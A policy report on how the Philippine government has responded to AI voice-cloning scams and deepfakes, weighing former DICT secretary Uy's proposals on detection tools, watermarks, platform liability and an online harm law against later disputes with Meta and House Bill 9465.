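In the one real case Uy mentioned, a mother received a text, supposedly from her child, about an accident that had not happened. The scam did not require a cloned voice. A scammer can learn a pet name from social media, but Uy's advice is still sound. On 4 December 2026 Nartatez warned of scammers who clone relatives' voices, and police told the public to check a caller's identity through another channel, however familiar the voice or face. The Manila Chinese-language daily 菲律宾商报 reported the warning in *菲國警警告AI詐騙 親人聲音可能假的* (2026).

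### The checking service

Uy also wanted people to be able to check suspicious messages through eReport, an existing reporting feature in the government's eGov app. A user would forward a message, and the system would compare it with a database, with some help from AI. It would warn the user if others had lost money to the same scam, and the user would then decide whether to reply. "We're still working on that platform," he said, according to the Presidential Communications Office transcript.

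The reporting part already existed by then. Dela Cruz (2024) wrote in *Report scam SMS via eGov app* that a month earlier the CICC had asked people to send the numbers behind scam texts through eReport, which passed them to the NTC for blocking. But in Acebuche's guide of March 2025, just after Uy left office, the user still fills in a form, uploads up to five screenshots and submits them for investigation. The guide mentions no automatic verdict to help the person who received the text, so the DICT seems to have built only the reporting part, which helps the government.

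Others later built tools closer to his idea. The CICC now has a chatbot, separate from eReport, that answers questions about suspicious messages and takes complaints. Proto, which supplies the chatbot, reported in *CICC scales national scam reporting 838.6% in a single quarter* that interactions grew from 2,021 in its first quarter to 18,968 in the next. That total includes people filing complaints, so it does not show how many checked a message in time. NoypiGeeks reported that a professor at National University Manila has built a free website that rates a pasted message red, yellow or green and explains why.

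### Two of Uy's statistics

In the same interview Uy said that Singapore had the world's highest "per capita" loss to scams, an average of S$5,000 "per person". He named no source, but the figure is close to one in a 2023 survey by the Global Anti-Scam Alliance, which ranked Singapore first with an average loss of US$4,031, or about S$5,400. According to the alliance's Singapore results, this average covers only the 13% of respondents who had lost money. Across everyone surveyed, the average loss comes to about S$700.

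Police recorded even lower losses. According to ZDNET's *Singapore struggles with scams as cybercrime cases keep climbing*, Singapore's victims lost S$651.8 million in 2023. That is around S$110 per resident. The average loss per reported case was S$13,999, though more than half of the cases involved S$2,000 or less.

Uy's claim that cybercrime had become more profitable than drugs is harder to check, and he gave no source for that either. The Global Anti-Scam Alliance estimated that victims worldwide lost US$1.026 trillion to scams, but a comparison of profits would require knowing how much criminals kept after costs, from both scams and drugs. The estimate is also uncertain. For Singapore, the alliance's survey implies losses about five times what the police recorded. Unreported fraud explains some of the gap, but nobody knows how much.

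### How much fraud there is, and how much of it uses AI

The Philippine figures are even further apart. Nuval (2026), in *More Filipinos encounter scams in 2026*, reports that the alliance's 2026 survey found 84% of Filipino adults had encountered a scam in the past year, up from 77% in 2025. The survey put total losses at P121.8 billion, or P10,427 per victim, which implies about 11.7 million victims. According to Newsbytes.PH's *CICC launches ScamSafe as scam threats persist*, the CICC received 9,834 reports of online scams between January and mid-December 2025, down from 14,529 a year earlier. In late 2023, Ramos put annual losses at about P1 billion.

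Under-reporting explains part of this. In the same survey, only 4% told the authorities, according to Quiambao's *Only 4% report scams to authorities as PH exposure climbs* (2026). But 4% of 11.7 million is more than 450,000 people, so either most of them went to some other office or the survey overstates the losses. A fall in official reports is therefore poor evidence that fraud is falling. In June 2026, a separate household survey by Social Weather Stations found that a record 8% of families had been victims of cybercrime in the previous six months, up from 5.8% in March, according to Newsbytes.PH's *Cybercrime victimization hits record 8% as lawmaker seeks easier reporting* (2026). That category includes hacked accounts and cyberbullying as well as scams.

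Text messages also remain the most common scam channel in the alliance's survey, at 68%, even though Whoscall's count fell sharply. Both figures can be right, because the survey counts a person as having encountered a scam after just one scam text in a year.

None of these figures counts fraud that used AI separately. Warnings of such fraud have multiplied. In January 2026 the CICC told small businesses that criminals were cloning owners' voices and faces to deceive staff and clients (Mitra, 2026, *CICC warns SMEs of rising deepfake cloning scams*), and in April the privacy commission warned of AI-generated calls. PwC cites a 4,500% rise in deepfake-related fraud in 2023 but gives no number of cases, and a rise that steep usually starts from very few. People also use the term "AI" loosely. De Guzman's example of scammers using AI was generating random phone numbers to see which ones people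 answer, which a very simple program can do.

Vishing, or phishing by phone call, is the police category most likely to include cloned voices. Police recorded about 80 cases in 2025, down 86.4% from 589 the year before, according to Fermin (2026), in *AI Scams Rising While Cybercrime Reports Falling, What’s Going On?*. Because so few victims report, the drop doesn't show that voice cloning is rare, but it also doesn't support the idea that cloning has overtaken ordinary fraud.

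## Detection, labels and platform liability: Uy's proposals and the objections

Uy's advice to phone the child back relies on the person who receives a fake to check it. His other proposals would shift some of that work to the state, the companies that make AI generators, or the social media platforms. His successors concentrated on the platforms, especially Meta, which owns Facebook.

### Detection with and without an original

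In his August 2024 Palace interview, Uy said that software could distinguish altered images from real ones, but that "you need to actually have a copy of the original one", according to the Presidential Communications Office transcript. He was describing a comparison, in which an examiner finds the footage the forger started from and the software shows where the two versions differ. This is strong evidence because anyone can look at both. It also works on cheapfakes, such as the re-edited Vice Ganda endorsements, once someone finds the original.

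But some fakes have no original. There was no real recording of Marcos giving the order in the fake audio, for example, so an examiner would need a detector that works on the suspect file alone. Developers train this software on many real and fake recordings until it can pick up small traces that AI generators leave in a picture or a voice, and it then scores new files. So detection does not always require the original, as Uy suggested, but it is less reliable without one. A new generator may leave different traces, and compression can erase them when people upload or forward a video. The detector may also miss a cheapfake.

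*Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra et al., 2025) tested detectors on fakes that had circulated online in 2024. Freely available detectors did far worse than they had on older test collections. Commercial detectors did better than the free ones but worse than human forensic analysts.

### What the CICC bought

Ramos, the CICC's director, said the government had enough technology, but that what worked now might not work a month later. He told a forum that the subscription was expensive because the software had several uses, including monitoring for content meant to destabilise the country, according to the Presidential Communications Office. In October 2024 ABS-CBN News put the cost at P10 million a year, citing the CICC.

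An official demonstrated a detection tool to a House panel in February 2025. It displays a red X within 30 seconds if a video is a deepfake, according to Manila Bulletin's *DICT tells House panel*. On 20 March, Ramos announced a national deepfake task force and a detection tool from Ensign, a Singapore company. Manila Bulletin's *Gov't launches anti-deepfake task force, AI tool* reported that the government had evaluated four products and bought 500 licences for P2 million.

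That price is hard to reconcile with a P10 million subscription, so these were probably separate purchases. The larger sum may have paid for monitoring. Arizona State University's *Country Profile Philippines* records that Comelec, the DICT and the CICC used a commercial "social listening" platform around the 2025 elections to find viral misinformation and gauge public sentiment. Officials can use such a platform to see that a video is spreading, but they still have to work out whether it is genuine.

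The CICC's detector was supposed to be 95% accurate, according to *Deepfakes, cyber attacks to rise due to 2025 elections*. Its usefulness depends on how many of the videos it checks are fake. Suppose it correctly identifies 95% of real videos and 95% of fakes. If officials scan 1,000 videos and 50 are fake, it will catch about 48 of them and wrongly flag about 48 real ones, so a flag is as likely to be wrong as right. If fact-checkers submit only suspicious videos, and half of those are fake, a flag will be right 95% of the time. The tool is therefore much better suited to checking a doubtful clip than to scanning a whole platform.

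The tool may also perform below 95% in real use. The House demonstration used fakes of Tom Cruise and Mark Zuckerberg, so it did not show how well the tool handles a Filipino mayor speaking a regional language. The official said the tool takes snapshots of the video. If it examines only those images, it would have missed the fake Marcos audio, which played over a slideshow of ships.

The government was also late in distributing its deepfake and scam detection app. *Anti-deepfake, scam detector app coming* (Flores, 2025) reports that on 10 April 2025, a month before the vote, the Palace press officer, Claire Castro, said "we're just waiting" for the app, which would go to Comelec and accredited fact-checkers.

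### Watermarks and disclosure

In Singapore in October 2024, Uy proposed that AI companies watermark whatever their products generate. People could still watch a deepfake, but they would see a warning. He said the DICT was "working with the AI providers" and named OpenAI and Google, but he described something looser than an agreement, saying only that providers were "consulting the governments". The DICT did make a deal with Google Cloud in June 2026, but its aim was to expand AI use and strengthen cybersecurity in government agencies, according to Newsbytes.PH's *DICT, Google Cloud ink pact for AI, cybersecurity for gov't services* (2026).

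A watermark has an advantage over a detector because the company that generates an image knows it is artificial, and nobody has to guess afterwards. When Uy spoke, Google was already embedding an invisible pattern called SynthID in generated images, and OpenAI was attaching a record of origin to each image file. OpenAI warned that a screenshot removes this record and that most social media platforms strip it out on upload.

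An embedded pattern is harder to lose, though an attacker can still damage it. Kassis and Hengartner (2025) attacked seven image-watermarking schemes in *UnMarker*, and afterward even the most resistant watermark was detectable in only 43% of images.

A forger can also avoid watermarks by choosing a generator that doesn't add them, including one that runs on the forger's own computer. If the public learns to expect watermarks, an unmarked fake may look more trustworthy. A watermark shows only that someone used AI, not that the content is false. Watermarks would mostly catch people who use the big companies' products and don't try to hide that they used AI.

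A modest rule may be enough for honest campaigns, though. The election lawyer Ona Caritos wanted Comelec to regulate the use of AI but not content (Galaura, 2024, *COMELEC urged to regulate AI and deepfakes, not content*). Her organisation, the Legal Network for Truthful Elections, had found that content regulation in other countries led to "censorship and abuse". She preferred that campaigns disclose their use of AI and that platforms label it, and Comelec's disclosure rule came close to this. DICT Undersecretary Dy went further and backed a ban on AI-generated content against candidates (Solano, 2024, *Fake, AI-generated content a ‘major threat’ this coming elections*).

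### Are platforms like banks?

Uy called the platforms "enablers" of fraud and disinformation and wanted a law to penalise them. He compared them with banks, which can face penalties under anti-money-laundering law for making a crime possible even if they did not commit it. He argued that platforms are "in full control" of their services and governments are not, so the platforms should carry more of the responsibility.

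Philippine law requires banks to identify their customers, keep records and report suspicious or very large transactions, and penalizes those that fail to do so. It does not punish a bank merely because a money launderer had an account there. An equivalent law for platforms would require them to verify advertisers, keep records for investigators and answer complaints within a fixed time, rather than fine them for every false post.

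The comparison with banks works best for paid advertising. When a scammer buys an advertisement that uses a celebrity's cloned face, the platform earns money from the fraud and can check the advertisement before it runs. The comparison fits ordinary posts less well, because a bank can spot a large cash deposit without deciding whether anybody is telling the truth, and if it reports an innocent customer, the report stays confidential. A platform that fears fines will tend to delete anything doubtful, which may include posts by people who have done nothing wrong.

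Oliver Xavier Reyes, who teaches law at the University of the Philippines, gave Uy some support at the same forum as Caritos. He argued that regulating platforms is "more constitutionally sound" than regulating campaigns because it does not restrict the campaigns' own speech. Philippine courts accept rules about the time, place or manner of speech more readily than rules about its subject. Reyes added that platforms profit from engagement, so the state could regulate them as commercial businesses. His argument supports advertising checks and disclosure more than orders to remove false posts, which would require officials to judge what each post says.

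The law also has to be able to reach a platform, and Uy complained that many had no office in the country, or at best "a skeleton crew". He pointed to Malaysia, which had just announced that social media services with at least eight million users there would need a licence. He called this a law, but it was a regulator's framework under an existing communications act. Licensing lets a government penalise a platform by withdrawing its licence. But when the requirement took effect in January 2025, Malaysia's regulator reported that TikTok and WeChat had licences, while X had not applied because it said it had fewer than eight million users in Malaysia. The strongest sanction is to block the service, which would punish every user along with the company. A government could also use this power against a platform that hosts its critics.

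### One law for every online harm

Uy wanted one broad law because laws are read strictly, so one that names a single technique soon becomes dated. He also thought the country already had too many laws to keep track of easily. Esguerra (2024) reported in *DICT chief calls for ‘comprehensive’ law vs. cyber-related offenses* that Uy thought one law would be easier to enforce. His model was Singapore's "online harm law", under which, he said, any online conduct that causes harm is an offence.

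Singapore has several separate laws instead of a single one like that. The Protection from Online Falsehoods and Manipulation Act (POFMA) of 2019 covers false statements, a 2022 law covers online safety, and the Online Criminal Harms Act of 2023 lets officials order action against content linked to listed crimes, including scams. In October 2024 its parliament added a law on election deepfakes, the kind of specific law that Uy wanted to avoid. Dy was recommending it as a model that same week. It prohibits AI-generated or manipulated content that shows a candidate saying or doing something they did not, and it covers people who share or boost such content.

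That law also suggests that legislators could address his worry about outdated statutes by defining the deception without specifying the technology. A ban on realistic recordings that falsely show a person saying something would cover cheapfakes as well as fakes made with future software.

A ban on "harm" would be much vaguer. People need to know in advance what is forbidden, and such a ban could cover a report that exposes a corrupt mayor, because the report harms the mayor. The broad wording might not help prosecutors either, because a judge would read it just as strictly.

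### A government reply beside the post

Uy also admired Singapore's practice of attaching the government's version of events to a disputed post, which he called a "right to reply". The post stays up, and readers see both versions and make up their own minds. This could help in the Philippines, where official corrections often reach few people, because a reply attached to a fake would reach many of the people who see it.

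Under POFMA, a minister can order such a correction, but can also order the author to take the statement down or order that access to it be blocked. An author who objects must first ask the minister to reconsider and can then appeal to the High Court. Uy described only the correction order, which is the mildest of these powers. His example also doesn't fit the law, because he imagined someone expressing "an opinion or a comment" that the government feels is untrue, and Singapore's law covers only false statements of fact.

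The censorship objection is strongest when the government judges criticism of itself. In *Fake news bill in Philippines*, Cepeda (2026) reports that Jonathan Corpus Ong of the Sigla Research Center argues Singapore's law would not transfer well to the Philippines. Philippine officials have used criminal libel against their critics, and fact-checkers found that coordinated disinformation helped bring the Marcos administration to power. Letting the government publish replies but not remove content would answer much of this objection, provided it replied only on matters it really knows, such as whether the president gave an order.

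These measures would do little about private groups on Viber or Telegram, and Uy conceded that dealing with those would probably require a new law. Viber's groups are end-to-end encrypted, so the company cannot read the messages and can label or remove a fake only if a member reports it. Telegram could do more because its ordinary groups are not encrypted this way. Giving investigators routine access to private chats would expose everyone's conversations to catch a few forgeries. Without that access, members would mostly have to spot fakes themselves.

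### The dispute with Meta

Jay Ruiz, who headed the Presidential Communications Office (PCO) after Uy left the DICT, told a House hearing about a memo forged in the name of the Executive Secretary's office. The CICC certified that it was fake, but Meta refused to remove it. "Are we at the mercy of the platforms?" Ruiz asked. According to the PCO's *PCO Chief Ruiz stresses Meta's duty to stop fake news*, the platforms cited freedom of expression, their own community standards and each user's responsibility for their own account.

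This example is a good one for his side, because the government can tell whether its own office issued a memo, and removing a forgery does little obvious harm to public debate. Ruiz also said that Singapore fines platforms up to 6% of revenue for disinformation, but that figure is the maximum under the European Union's Digital Services Act. Singapore's law, POFMA, caps the fine for a platform that disobeys an order at S$1 million, with further daily fines.

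Marcos was more cautious than his officials. At a meeting on the DICT's programmes, he said any measure must be clear about what it regulates and must not infringe on free expression, according to the Presidential Communications Office's *PBBM underscores need for strong mechanism and clear regulation against fake news*. Uy's successor, Henry Aguda, answered that international law allows some restrictions. International law allows them only where a law provides for them and they are necessary.

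On 2 May 2025, ten days before the election, the DICT and the CICC met Meta to ask for faster removals. Aguda called slow responses "not acceptable" and wanted moderators who understood Filipino humour and regional dialects, as ABS-CBN's *Make fake news takedowns faster, Meta told by DICT and cybercrime watchdog* reported. Meta's representative said the company had already removed thousands of fake accounts and pages. The EU observers recorded that Meta approved Comelec's requests quickly, but those were a separate stream, and a platform may respond faster to an election commission during a campaign than to a ministry.

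In 2026, Aguda wrote to Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, asking for earlier detection, quicker removals, a dedicated contact for the government and more openness about how Meta handles harmful content, according to PhilSTAR Tech's *DICT calls on Meta to tighten fake news controls* (2026). The letter followed reports from the PCO's anti-fake-news desk about posts targeting Marcos and other senior officials, and the government cited a penal code article on publishing false information. Critics of government removal powers fear requests like this, which start with posts about the president, although some of the posts may well have been false and rumours about oil prices can cause panic.

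Officials disagreed about Meta's conduct. In May 2026 Melvin Matibag, director of the National Bureau of Investigation, called the company "very supportive" and said his bureau had removed more than 2,000 fake accounts during his tenure (Escosio, 2026, *NBI seeks law vs troll farms, AI deepfakes*). In August, after the DICT and the CICC had repeatedly complained that Meta was hard to reach without a full office in the country, the two sides agreed in Singapore to set up a working group (Newsbytes.PH, 2026, *DICT, Meta agree to form working group on harmful content, online threats*). On 27 August, the day the agreement was reported, Castro said there was no move to ban Facebook for now and called it responsive to requests (Sarabia, 2026, *Palace says no Facebook ban for now*).

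The House was less satisfied and held up the DICT's budget in September. Deputy Speaker Janette Garin said lawmakers believed the department lacked the authority or resolve to confront the platforms, according to Newsbytes.PH's *House holds DICT budget over weak response to online harms* (2026). The DICT then had to withdraw its claim that the House had called on Zuckerberg to appear at a hearing, even as it urged the media to avoid misinformation, according to Newsbytes.PH's *DICT backtracks on claim House called Zuckerberg to hearing* (2026). This small mistake shows why it is awkward for a ministry to judge what is false.

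On 24 November 2026, Meta and the DICT, now under Secretary Robert Joseph de Claro, signed a memorandum on scams, deepfakes and child exploitation. Newsbytes.PH's *DICT, Meta sign online safety deal after months of talks* (2026) describes an agreement to strengthen cooperation, which falls far short of the penalties Uy wanted.

### The House bill

House Bill 9465, the Digital Media Anti-False Information Act, has gone further than any other legislation since Uy's departure. The House passed it on 3 June 2026 by 286 votes to three, with seven abstentions, according to Newsbytes.PH's *House passes bill targeting troll farms, fake accounts* (2026). People who knowingly spread false information with intent to cause "verifiable public harm" or threaten national security could go to prison for six to 12 years and pay a fine of P500,000 to P2 million. The bill also covers AI-generated or manipulated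 images, video and audio released without disclosure and intended to mislead the public.

Parts of the bill resemble what Uy asked for. It would require platforms to open local offices, disclose sponsored content and publish transparency reports, according to Manila Bulletin's *House OKs anti-fake news, troll farms bill on 3rd reading* (2026). The DICT would oversee compliance, and the bill would also cover messaging services, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Media Anti-False Information Act (HB 9465)* (2026).

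But the heaviest penalties fall on individuals. Josalee Deinla of the National Union of Peoples' Lawyers says in CIVICUS Lens' *Responding to disinformation can’t mean giving the government a mandate* (2026) that platforms would face only administrative penalties and written warnings. Government agencies would have to correct their own misleading statements but would face no penalty for failing to do so. She accepts that regulating advertising and recommendation systems "makes sense" and objects mainly to the prison terms. Uy saw the platforms as the enablers, so for him this division of penalties would be nearly the wrong way round.

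The bill's supporters point to its exemptions for journalism, satire, academic work and criticism of the government. Its lead author, the president's son Sandro Marcos, has called the worries about censorship "actually very valid" but denied any intention to censor. Journalists from 67 newsrooms have signed a statement against the bill. Its wording is also unclear about who could be convicted. Cepeda reports that a conviction requires actual knowledge that the information is false. Deinla reads the bill as also covering "reckless disregard for the truth". On that reading, someone who believed a deepfake and shared it without checking could be convicted if prosecutors also proved intent to cause harm.

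Other proposals would give officials more direct power over posts. *More moves to regulate online disinformation* (Chua, 2026) describes pending bills that would let authorities order removals and punish those who refuse. According to Deinla, one Senate bill would give the Justice Department's cybercrime office power to block content or have it taken down. The Supreme Court struck down a similar power in 2014 because it let the department block material without a court order.

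In August 2026 the Senate committee responsible for these bills had no chairman and had not begun discussing them. On 2 September, House Bill 9465 was still awaiting Senate approval.
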